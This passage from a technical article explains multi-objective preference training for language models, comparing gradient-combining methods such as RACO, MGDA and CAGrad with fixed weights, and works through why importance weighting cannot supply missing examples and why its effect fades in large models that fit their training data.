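| PCGrad, averaged | (0.50, −0.91) | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.37, −0.67) | 0.82 | 0.21 |

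The plain average lowers the helpfulness loss but raises the harmlessness loss. The other three rules lower both losses by making the full answer rarer on the first prompt and more common on the second. With small enough steps, MGDA stops when the model gives the full answer 44% of the time on both prompts. Both losses fall because the logarithmic loss is higher for an uneven split than for an even one.

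The improvement comes only from moving probability between answers that the data already contain. A fixed weight of 0.27 on helpfulness would have produced the same improvement, because the weighted loss then has its minimum at exactly the point where MGDA stops.

### RACO

Chen and colleagues' own method, RACO, applies CAGrad to DPO losses and lets the user choose the weights. The average gradient g₀ becomes the weighted sum of the objectives' gradients. CAGrad then computes a second set of coefficients, p, for the correction that protects the objective doing worst. With very unequal weights, this correction can override the user's weights. In the two-prompt example, with weights of 0.05 on helpfulness and 0.95 on harmlessness, CAGrad gives helpfulness a coefficient of 0.69.

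RACO limits each coefficient to the user's weight for that objective:

$$\tilde p_i=\min(p_i,w_i),\qquad \tilde G=\sum_i \tilde p_i g_i,\qquad d=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}$$

If G̃ is zero, the method uses g₀. In the example, the coefficients (0.69, 0.31) become (0.05, 0.31), and the cosine between the correction and the weighted gradient rises from −0.46 to 0.98. On a single conflicting pair, clipping changes nothing because the correction already contains only one of the two opposite gradients.

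Chen and colleagues prove that, with two objectives and a small enough step size, clipping never reduces the guaranteed one-step decrease in the weighted loss. After one step in the example, the weighted loss is 0.39 with clipping, 0.44 with CAGrad and 0.42 with the plain weighted gradient. Part of the improvement over the plain gradient comes from a longer step, since the correction now adds to g₀ almost in full.

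After 100 steps, the order has changed. The last column of this table gives the fixed helpfulness weight whose minimum has the same two losses, calculated from Chen and colleagues' figures.

| Method | Helpfulness loss | Harmlessness loss | Weighted loss | Equivalent fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted gradient | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
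| CAGrad with clipping | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Up to rounding, all three methods are on the Pareto front, so they differ only in their trade-offs. The plain gradient is closest to the trade-off the user asked for, and the other two methods are still moving toward it.

#### What the convergence result promises

Chen and colleagues prove that, for any c below 1 and a small enough fixed step size, every limit point of RACO's training is a critical point of the user's weighted loss and is therefore Pareto-critical. Following the plain weighted gradient leads toward the same set of points, so RACO adds no new kind of endpoint. It may still reach a different point in that set, since a neural network's loss can have many critical points.

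Pareto-critical is also a weak description. On one conflicting pair, every value of z qualifies, including the coin toss between A and B. The theorem rules out any small parameter change that improves all the losses to first order, but a much better model may exist farther away in parameter space. Improvement here also means improvement only on the preference pairs in the dataset. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown global Pareto optimality, that their proof covers exact gradients rather than the minibatch gradients used in practice, and that it gives no guarantee for new data.

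#### Summaries

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People labeled which summary in each pair was better, and the shorter one always counted as more concise. The objectives conflicted on 60% of the pairs. Chen and colleagues compared their method with AMoPO, which adapts the weighting of several preference losses without training reward models, and with a plain weighted sum of DPO losses.

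With unequal weights, the comparison methods generally improved the favoured objective and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO was the only method that improved Llama's conciseness. Across five weights from 0.2 to 0.8, it had the best front on both models. It also had the better front when Chen and colleagues replaced conciseness with faithfulness to the post and scored new summaries of 2,000 posts.

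RACO's measured advantage in quality and conciseness comes from the minority of pairs where the two objectives agree. The evaluation averaged σ(log π(winner) − log π(loser)) for each objective over 2,000 held-out pairs. On a conflicting pair, one objective's winner is the other's loser, so the two scores always add up to 1. Both averages can therefore rise together only if the model improves on pairs where the objectives agree.

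#### Safety

Chen and colleagues used BeaverTails for helpfulness and harmlessness, with the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. They report better fronts for RACO on all four models. They also had GPT-5.1 compare RACO's answers with those of the other two methods, with instructions to put harmlessness first.

With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53.0% and 76.5% of the comparisons. With equal weights, it won between 47.0% and 71.1%. With a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness, it won 63.9% and 78.9% on the instruction-tuned Qwen model. On the base Qwen and instruction-tuned Gemma models, it lost three of the four match-ups, with win rates of 43.4% to 47.6% in those three. Chen and colleagues attribute these losses to the rival methods giving up much more helpfulness for a little extra harmlessness, which this judge rewards.

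These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 166. If there were 166 comparisons, the margin of error is about 7.6 percentage points either way, so the three losses could be due to chance, and so could a win rate of 53%.

Some of RACO's answers resemble C. When a user described a plan to break a man's bicycle brakes, the Gemma base model trained with RACO advised against it and suggested talking to the man or reporting him. The version trained with AMoPO called it a great plan. Chen and colleagues had first fine-tuned the base models on BeaverTails answers, so the model may have learned this kind of reply before RACO training.

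### Conflicts in particular layers

Hoang and colleagues treated each language in multilingual fine-tuning as an objective. They translated 1,630 English training examples into seven other languages and tracked the gradients layer by layer. The gradients conflicted mainly in particular layers, often early or late ones. Gradients from different languages often conflicted throughout training in Llama-3-8B, but mostly agreed in Qwen3-8B, with occasional sharp conflicts.

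Hoang and colleagues therefore apply MGDA, PCGrad or CAGrad separately to each block of parameters. Across four models, this raised average scores on the training languages by 0.8 to 1.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning with balanced sampling of languages. The gain was 0.9 to 2.7 points on five languages absent from the fine-tuning data.

The higher scores did not come from working block by block. Applying the same rules to single layers, to blocks of various sizes and to the whole model at once gave average scores within 1.3 points of each other. On the larger Qwen model, the block and whole-model versions scored almost the same. The advantage of blocks is that they use less memory than the whole-model version. Peak use on the 4-billion-parameter model was 39.1 GB with blocks, 55.2 GB with the whole-model version and 36.3 GB with ordinary fine-tuning.

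Multilingual conflict also differs from the conflict in the medicine prompt, because every training example has a good answer in its own language. The languages interfere because they share parameters, and a better mixture of gradients can plausibly reduce that interference. Splitting the parameters into blocks would not help with a single conflicting pair, because the two gradients are opposite in every block, so MGDA and PCGrad return zero in each one.

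*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAPO, which divides each gradient by its length, or by the length squared, before applying MGDA. It does this because MGDA's shortest vector leans towards the objective with the smallest gradient, often the one that needs least work. To save memory, GAPO calculates the mixture from the last layer alone. The layer result casts some doubt on this shortcut, since the last layer may not represent conflicts elsewhere in the network.

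The rescaling still appears to help. In reinforcement learning on Mistral-7B with prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, MGDA scored 7.34 for helpfulness and 5.94 for harmlessness, while GAPO scored 7.48 and 7.92 when it divided each gradient by its length. P-GAPO, a variant for users who want a particular trade-off, replaces MGDA with a fixed-weight sum of the rescaled gradients.

### Do tuned weights do as well?

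In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) ran large-scale experiments on language and vision tasks and found that specialised multi-task methods gave no improvement beyond what traditional optimisation could achieve. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) argue that fixed weights match the specialised methods when the weights are tuned well.

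Kurin and colleagues add the losses with equal weights, without tuning, and use standard techniques from single-task training, such as dropout and early stopping. In image classification and reinforcement learning, no specialised method consistently beat this baseline. On a two-task digit benchmark, for example, the confidence intervals from ten runs overlapped. The researchers suspect that earlier papers underestimated the baseline because they used too little regularisation and didn't account enough for variation between runs. They also point out that several papers reported results on validation data, which makes overfitting easier. They think the specialised methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do.

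Fixed weights can also fail to reach solutions that methods for combining gradients find. In a toy problem built by Liu and colleagues, gradient descent on the average loss got stuck from two of five starting points, because one task's gradient dominated the other's and training bounced between the walls of a steep valley. MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad all reached the Pareto set. In Hu and colleagues' narrow networks, no fixed weights selected the balanced solutions found by methods that combine gradients. Neither result shows that large language models have the same difficulty.

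The newer language-model experiments only partly answer the objection. Hoang and colleagues' balanced sampling equalises how often each language appears, but it doesn't search for the best weight on each. Chen and colleagues tried five weights, but only one of them, 0.5, was between 0.35 and 0.65. Most of the available trade-offs lie in that range at β = 0.1, the default in the training library they used, because conflicting pairs are so sensitive to the weight. Chen and colleagues also chose c, a setting that the plain weighted loss doesn't have, separately for different models, with values from 0.4 to 0.8. A fairer test would put the same effort into trying more closely spaced weights and choosing when to stop training.

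## Why weights cannot supply missing examples

A developer who has a few joint examples can also weight the examples themselves. If 20 answers in a set of 10,000 are both helpful and harmless, each of the 20 can count for as much as hundreds of the others. Statisticians developed the theory of this weighting for a related problem, where a model is trained on data from one population and used on another.

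### Importance weights and support

Let q(x) be the probability of example x in the training distribution, and p(x) its probability in the *target distribution*, the one the developer cares about. *Importance weighting* multiplies the loss ℓ(x) on each example by w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The average weighted loss under q then equals the average loss under p:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w(x)\,\ell(x)]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x)=\mathbb{E}_p[\ell(x)]$$

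The *support* of a distribution is the set of examples that it gives non-zero probability. The calculation works only if the support of q covers the support of p, because otherwise some examples in the target have q(x) = 0 and no weight.

*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) describes a hypothetical dataset for predicting heart failure, with sex as one of the inputs. If the dataset has too few women, weights can restore the balance. For example, if women make up 1% of the data and 50% of the target population, each woman gets a weight of 50 and each man about 0.5. But if the dataset has only men, no weights can make it resemble the general population, because there are no women's records to weight. The men all get the same weight, so the model is still trained on the original all-male data.

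Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that when the training data miss part of the target, the weighted loss is lower than the true loss for every classifier, because the missing part adds nothing to the sum. This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on men and 0.9 on women, and another has 0.2 on both. The second is better for a general population that is half men and half women, with a loss of 0.2 against 0.5. But on the men-only data the weighted losses are 0.05 and 0.1, so weighted training picks the first.

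A dataset can lack an answer that its source sometimes produces. The reference model gives C, the careful and useful answer to the medicine prompt, once in 10,000 tries on average, so 37% of samples of 10,000 answers would contain no C. Weights only change how much the answers already in a sample count, so they cannot supply C to a developer who has one of those samples, just as they cannot add women to the men-only data.

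Dockès and colleagues describe a way to estimate weights by training a classifier to tell training examples from target examples, then converting its predicted probabilities into weights. High accuracy is also a warning that the two distributions barely overlap. However, this check needs some target examples, which a developer without joint answers does not have.

### Twenty joint examples in 10,000

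Suppose now that the joint examples exist but are rare, with 20 in a set of 10,000. To give them half of the total weight, the developer can set their weights to 499 each and leave the other 9,980 at 1. A common measure of what this costs is the *effective sample size*:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{19{,}960^2}{4{,}990{,}000}\approx 80$$

The weighted set estimates an average over the target about as precisely as 80 examples drawn from the target would. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to an approximation, N/(1 + Var(w)), for N examples whose weights average 1. They consider it loose because it leaves out both the quantity being estimated and the examples themselves.

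Even 80 is too high here. The 9,980 ordinary examples determine their half of the average almost exactly, so nearly all the error comes from the other half, which depends on 20 answers. Because the formula uses only the weights, it would still return 80 if the 20 joint examples were copies of one answer. If the developer pasted each joint example into the file 499 times instead of weighting it, the formula would return 19,960, although the file would contain no new information.

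### How far the weighted loss can be wrong

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, bound the error for losses between 0 and 1. For one fixed model and m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R\le \hat R_w+\frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3m}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where R is the true average loss on the target, R̂_w is the average weighted loss on the training examples, M is the largest weight and d₂ is the expected squared weight. The weights average 1 under the training distribution, so d₂ is 1 + Var(w), and m/d₂ is the effective sample size again.

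If joint examples make up 0.2% of the training distribution and half of the target, their weight is 250, everything else has a weight of about 0.5, and d₂ is about 125. With 10,000 training examples, the true loss could exceed the weighted loss by as much as 0.32 at 95% confidence. If those examples came from the target itself, the margin would be 0.025. Training also involves choosing a model, and Cortes and colleagues extend the bound to a choice from a finite set. For a million candidate models, the margin is 0.93, which is almost uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

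These are worst-case figures, and the actual error may be much smaller. But Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the candidates include a model that is always wrong, there is a fixed positive probability that the weighted loss of some candidate is off by at least √((d₂ − 1)/4m), or 0.056 in this example. The guaranteed probability is below 1%, so the lower bound mainly shows that the error's dependence on d₂ is not an artefact of the proof.

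A huge weight does little harm if the examples that have it are rare enough in both distributions. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) compares two bell curves with the same width and means of 0 and 0.05. The ratio between them grows without limit far from the centre, but hardly any points fall there under either curve, so d₂ is only about 1.0025. The joint examples are rare in the training data but common in the target, so their large weights can do much more harm.

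Weighting can fail in practice even when every target point has some chance of appearing in training. Cortes and colleagues drew training points from two round clusters and tested on two target clusters, one of which had the same centre as a training cluster. When the training clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the target clusters, the error fell quickly as the training set grew. At 0.3 times the width, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points. The expected squared weight is finite only when the width ratio is above about 0.71. Kouw and Loog (2019) write in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* that when the weights vary too much, training usually concentrates on a few heavily weighted examples and the classifier generalises badly.

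### What clipping gives up

Developers often clip the weights, replacing any weight above a cap with the cap. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* describes a smoother alternative, which raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. The next table shows both methods applied to the 20 joint examples, with the weight of every other example held at 1.

| Treatment | Weight per joint example | Joint share of total weight | Effective sample size |
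|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 0.2% | 10,000 |
| Square root of the full weight | 22.3 | 4.3% | 5,447 |
| Clipped at 50 | 50 | 9.1% | 2,010 |
| Clipped at 100 | 100 | 16.7% | 683 |
| Full weight | 499 | 50% | 80 |

Capping the weights at 50 increases the effective sample size, which makes the estimate steadier. But the estimate then applies to a distribution in which only 9% of answers are joint examples, instead of the 50% the developer wanted.

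Cortes and colleagues tried clipping the weights on the easier of their two cluster problems. This made no difference until the cap reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it increased the error. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are correct, as they are in the joint-example case, than when they come from bad estimates of the ratio.

Grouping worked better. This method sorts the examples by weight into bands and gives each example the average weight of its band. With the number of bands chosen by cross-validation, the error fell faster than it did with the full weights. But grouping does little to help the developer with 20 joint examples. Those examples already have the same weight, so grouping can change it only by putting them in a band with other answers, which lowers it.

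Weighting can make predictions worse even when the dataset is large. Dockès and colleagues predicted whether participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, smoked. They trained on 90,000 people, 90% from the youngest fifth and 10% from the oldest fifth, then tested on a group with the proportions reversed. They also ran the experiment with the age groups swapped. Weights that exactly corrected the age proportions would reduce the effective sample to about 11,000. Weighting improved a linear classifier but made gradient boosting, a more flexible method, worse. Gradient boosting had already learned the pattern in both age groups, so the weights only made its fit noisier.

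### Estimating the reward of an answer nobody recorded

Preference training has the same gap. The closest studied case is a system that logs its actions and the reward each one earned, such as a website that records which ads it showed and who clicked. To estimate how well a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) would have done, an analyst multiplies each logged reward by the ratio of the new policy's probability of choosing that action to the old policy's. This ratio is an importance weight, also called an *inverse propensity score*.

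On the medicine prompt with equal weights, A (the full figures) and B (the refusal) each have a reward of 0.5, and C has 0.9. Suppose the log contains only A and B, in equal numbers. A new policy that gives C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each has a true average reward of 0.7. But each logged answer gets a weight of 0.5, so the estimate is only 0.25. The old policy, which chose between A and B with equal probability, scores 0.5, so the new policy looks much worse even though it gives better answers.

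Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that methods based on these weights can fail catastrophically when the log lacks some actions. They examine three ways round the problem, each of which has a counterpart on the medicine prompt:

- Restricting the actions means choosing only between A and B, which gives up on C.
- Restricting the policies means staying close to the one that produced the log, much as the penalty for departing from the reference model does.
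- Extrapolating the rewards means having a model predict what C would earn.

C can look attractive only through extrapolation, without any evidence about C. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) considers *doubly robust* estimates, which combine a reward model with weighted corrections from the log. The log has no data to correct the estimates for actions that never occur in it, so the bias depends on the reward model's error on those actions. Tamano's own method uses a user's earlier circumstances. For instance, a clinic's rules may forbid a treatment for a patient's present condition, while other patients with the same history did receive it. The method therefore still needs some records of the action, along with an assumption about how the reward model's errors behave.

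### The best policy under a penalty

In preference training, the penalty for departing from the reference model makes it possible to calculate how much C the developer can hope for. If r_w(y) is the weighted reward of answer y, the exact solution that DPO builds on gives the best policy as

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r_w(y)/\beta)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,\exp(r_w(y')/\beta)}$$

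Statisticians call this *exponential tilting*. The weights on the objectives appear only in the exponential, which only multiplies the probabilities the reference model already assigns.

With equal weights, C's reward is 0.4 higher than that of A or B, so its odds against the other two together are

$$\frac{\pi^*(C)}{1-\pi^*(C)}=\frac{0.0001}{0.9999}\,e^{0.4/\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, the exponential is about 55, which raises C's share of the answers from 0.01% to only 0.54%. Always giving C would add 0.4 to the reward, but the penalty would be 0.1 × log(10,000), or about 0.92.

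No other choice of w helps, because moving away from equal weights raises the reward of either A or B and leaves C's at 0.9. At w = 0.7, C's share falls to 0.14%. Raising both weights together helps, but doubling both is the same as halving β. The developer's remaining option is therefore to lower β, and C's share reaches one half when β is about 0.043.

The β that the developer needs falls slowly as C gets rarer. If the reference model produced C once in a million answers, π*(C) would reach one half at β = 0.029. If it produced C once in a billion answers, β would need to be 0.019. If π_ref(C) is exactly zero, π*(C) is zero for every w and every β.

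A language model's output layer ordinarily gives every possible text some probability, so the support condition usually holds in theory. In practice, training may never reach the best policy that the formula describes. A model sampling from the reference distribution would need 10,000 attempts on average to produce C once, while DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and has its own coverage requirements.

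### Lowering β magnifies errors in the reward

The calculation also assumes that C's reward of 0.9 is correct. If the reward model overrates an answer by ε, that answer's odds under the policy rise by a factor of exp(ε/β), so a β small enough to make C likely also amplifies the effect of every reward error.

| β | C's share with correct rewards | Factor applied to an answer's odds by an error of 0.2 |
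|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07% | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.54% | 7.4 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 55 |
| 0.043 | about 50% | about 100 |
| 0.03 | 98% | about 790 |

Suppose there is a fourth answer, D, which sounds careful but gets the dose wrong. It is as rare as C, and its true reward is 0.3 on both objectives, but the reward model scores it 1.0 on both. At β = 0.1, the best policy under this reward model gives D 1.5% of the time. At the β meant to raise C to 50%, it gives D 83% of the time and C only 8%. The true average reward falls to 0.37, below the 0.5 that the reference model got by choosing at random.

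An error like that is most likely where the reward model has the least data. Only one random pair in 5,000 contains C, so a set of 10,000 pairs would have about two. If the reward model learned a separate score for each answer, and the labels followed the preference model that DPO assumes, estimating C's weighted reward with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 220 pairs containing C. Collecting that many would take about 1.1 million random pairs, each labeled for every objective. Even then, an error of one standard error would change C's odds tenfold at β = 0.043. Giving the two pairs more weight doesn't help, because it doesn't make their labels less noisy. If no pairs contain C, the reward model can only extrapolate C's score from other answers.

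### Guesses can be right

The guess may still be a good one. All the calculations on the medicine prompt treat A, B and C as unrelated items, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. The support condition describes distributions and doesn't determine what a network can infer from related examples.

Fang and colleagues demonstrate both possibilities in a small experiment. They trained classifiers to separate red points from blue ones in a grid of four squares, using training data from only the two left squares. Weighting could not represent the two right squares, and the weighted loss understated the true loss, as their theorem implies. The classifier still did well on all four squares in one version of the problem, but failed completely in another.

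The paper's own method did well in both versions. It had four extra labelled points, one from each square, and added the two from the unseen squares to the training set, which gave it examples from the missing region. Without those two points, success depended on whether the pattern learned on the left happened to continue on the right. For a language model, the question is whether it can learn accurate figures from answers like A and caution from answers like B, then combine the two in an answer like C.

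## Why large models can end up ignoring the weights

Example weights matter most when a model can't fit every example, because some errors then remain and the weights influence which ones. A large enough network can fit all 10,000 examples in a dataset. If it does, giving each of 20 joint examples a weight of 499 may change the course of training but not the final model.

### Two examples and three parameters

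Linear regression shows how this happens. Suppose a model predicts θ·x from three parameters, and the training data are

$$x_1=(1,1,0),\ y_1=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_2=(0,1,1),\ y_2=-1$$

A perfect fit needs θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 and θ₂ + θ₃ = −1. Every vector of the form (1 − s, s, −1 − s) meets both conditions, so there are infinitely many perfect fits. The squared length of such a vector is 2 + 3s², so the shortest is (1, 0, −1), where s = 0.

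Now give the examples positive weights q₁ and q₂ and minimise the weighted squared error by gradient descent. Each step, of size η, is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_i q_i(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

Every step adds a multiple of x₁ and a multiple of x₂, so if training starts from zero, θ always has the form ax₁ + bx₂, or (a, a + b, b). To fit both examples perfectly, a and b must satisfy 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1, which gives a = 1 and b = −1. The weights don't appear in either equation, so they don't affect the solution, θ = (1, 0, −1).

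The weights do change the route. With η = 0.1, the parameters are as follows.

| Steps | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.46, 0.34, −0.12) | (0.40, 0, −0.40) | (0.12, −0.34, −0.46) |
| 100 | (0.87, 0.11, −0.76) | (0.99, 0, −0.99) | (0.76, −0.11, −0.87) |
| 1,000 | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, −1) |

After 10 steps, the model in the first column predicts about 0.8 for the first example and 0.2 for the second, whose label is −1. At that point, the three models predict 0.34, 0 and −0.34 for a new input, (0, 1, 0). After 1,000 steps, they all predict 0 for it.

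### From two examples to wide networks

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove much more general versions of this result in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the unweighted average loss. *Generalized reweighting* is any method that gives each example a weight at every step and follows the gradient of the weighted loss. The weights may be fixed or change during training. The class includes most forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which shifts weight towards whatever the model currently does worst on. It also seems to include gradient-combining rules such as MGDA when each objective has its own examples.

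Zhai and colleagues show that a linear regression model trained with weighted examples converges to the same parameters as ordinary training from the same starting point, and its training loss goes to zero. This holds if the training steps are small enough, no input is a weighted sum of the others, and each example's weight converges to a positive value. They checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO, which adjusts a weight for each group of examples, all reached the same parameters.

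The extension to neural networks relies on an approximation. When a network is very wide, its parameters move so little in training that its output stays close to

$$f(x;\theta_0)+(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

where θ₀ is the starting point. This expression is linear in θ, with the gradients at the start in the role of the inputs, so the earlier argument applies if those gradients are linearly independent. The theorem covers fully connected networks with smooth activations and a last layer whose weights start at zero, trained on squared error. As the width d grows, the gap between the reweighted and ordinary models' predictions shrinks at least as fast as d^(−1/4). Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that networks in this regime may not behave like ordinary ones, and that the theorem assumes training continues for long enough. A transformer is not a fully connected network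 either, so for language models the theorem is only suggestive.

#### Classification

Logistic loss never reaches a minimum on data that a model can classify perfectly, because making every correct prediction more confident always lowers the loss. The parameters grow without limit, and only their direction settles. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explained formally why fixed weights lose their effect in this setting. Zhai and colleagues later extended the linear case to changing weights, where the direction converges to the *maximum-margin classifier*, which keeps the closest training examples as far as possible from the boundary.

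*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple intuition for why the weights can have no effect. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point don't move the boundary that is farthest from all the points.

The shape of the loss leads to the same conclusion. For a confident correct prediction with margin m, the logistic loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives e^(−(m − ln w)), so a weight of 499 has the same effect as lowering the margin by 6.2. That change is large when margins are around 5 but hardly matters when they are around 1,000.

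#### Why a weak penalty does not help

An L2 penalty discourages large parameters, or large movements from the starting point, by adding their squared length to the loss. This makes the final model depend on the weights. In the two-example problem with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a penalty of (μ/2)‖θ‖² with μ = 0.001 gives (0.996, 0.003, −0.993), which is almost the answer without the penalty. With μ = 1, it gives (0.36, 0.24, −0.11). The weights now make a clear difference, but the model predicts 0.60 and 0.13 for examples labelled 1 and −1.

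Zhai and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally for wide networks trained on squared error. If the penalised model still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of an ordinary unpenalised model by at most order √ε. For logistic loss, they prove that a wide network with a weak penalty makes the same predictions as a maximum-margin classifier that ignores the weights, except near the decision boundary. The weights can therefore have much influence only if the penalty is strong enough to worsen the fit.

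### What happened in experiments

The theory followed puzzling experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2018). In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, they trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained each model for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship.

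Networks trained with the 17 different weightings gave a test image the same label 82% of the time on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is raised by comparing majority votes over nine runs. Even so, changing the weights by a factor of tens of thousands appears to have mattered no more than changing the random starting point.

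Flipping 5% of the labels didn't restore the effect of the weights, because the networks fitted the wrong labels too. Weighting also failed to correct for a shortage of one animal in the training set. Byrd and Lipton found a similar pattern in text when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. The effect of the more extreme weights faded, but only after more than 100 epochs, and people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

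Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, measured how error on small groups changes as models grow. One task was recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. They weighted each group by the inverse of its frequency and varied the width of the network from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group. The widest ones fitted every training image but misclassified more than 60% of their worst group, even though their average error was lower.

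The wide networks had apparently memorised the rare images and learned a shortcut for the rest, such as using gender to predict hair colour. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, this solution can have smaller parameters than one that relies on a noisy but genuine feature. With the shortcut, the model has to memorise only the few exceptions, whereas with the genuine feature it has to memorise a fixed fraction of the whole dataset. Training favours the solution with the smallest parameters, which is the shortcut when exceptions are rare enough.

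The same could happen to 20 joint examples in a set of 10,000. A model could learn which prompts usually get full answers and which get refusals, then memorize the 20 careful answers as exceptions. It would reproduce them perfectly on the training prompts but still choose between a full answer and a refusal on other prompts.

### Keeping the weights effective

#### Stopping early or penalising heavily

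One remedy is to prevent the model from fitting every training example. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary training with group DRO on two image tasks and on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, full fit | Group DRO, full fit | Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | Group DRO, early stopping |
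|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | no improvement | 77.7 |

Early stopping alone didn't produce these gains, since ordinary training with early stopping reached only 6.7%, 25.0% and 66.0%. Early stopping lowered group DRO's average accuracy by 1 to 4 points compared with training to full fit. Waterbirds is a partial exception to the theory, since group DRO beat ordinary training by 17 points there even when both classified every training image correctly. But a model with perfect accuracy can still have nonzero loss, and Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weights fades long after accuracy reaches 100%.

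Byrd and Lipton object that a developer can't choose a weight from the target distribution alone if its effect depends on when training stops or how strong the regularisation penalty is. A weight of 10 may act like 10 at one stopping point and like 2 at another. The type of regularisation also matters, since in their experiments an L2 penalty restored some of the effect but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

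#### Discarding common examples

*Subsampling* removes examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. In the hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the data, and a wide network's error on the worst group fell to 15.1%, with an average error of 11.1%. Its worst-group error was lower than that of the narrow network trained with weights, and its average error was about the same. With few common examples left, the shortcut no longer greatly reduces how much the network has to memorise.

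The method works less well when the rare group is tiny. With 20 joint examples, balancing this way would leave 40 examples in total. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that balancing Waterbirds by class instead of by group hurt performance because it removed too many images from the small minority groups. But weighting could make accuracy on the worst group collapse during training.

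Subsampling can also lose to weighting when the model cannot fit everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study the retraining of a network's last layer, where the number of parameters is often close to, but below, the number of examples. For two bell-shaped clusters and squared loss, they derive the weight on the rare class that equalises the error rates:

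$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

Here π₊ and π₋ are the shares of the rare and common classes, and δ is the number of parameters per example. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the usual weight is 4. With one parameter for every five examples, the formula gives 7. At this weight, the error is lower than with subsampling.

The formula applies only when δ is below 2π₊, meaning that the model has fewer parameters than twice the number of rare examples. Above that limit, no weight equalises the errors. For 20 joint examples the limit would be 40 parameters, if a theorem about very large datasets holds for so few.

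#### Changing the shape of the loss

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the exponential tail of the logistic loss and propose a loss that falls more slowly for confident predictions, like 1/m^α, where m is the margin. A weight then rescales the margin instead of shifting it, so its influence doesn't fade as the parameters grow. In the simplest case, where α = 1 and the training examples are orthogonal and of equal length, each margin is proportional to the cube root of its weight. A weight of 499 would make an example's margin about eight times as large as a weight of 1 would, however long training lasts.

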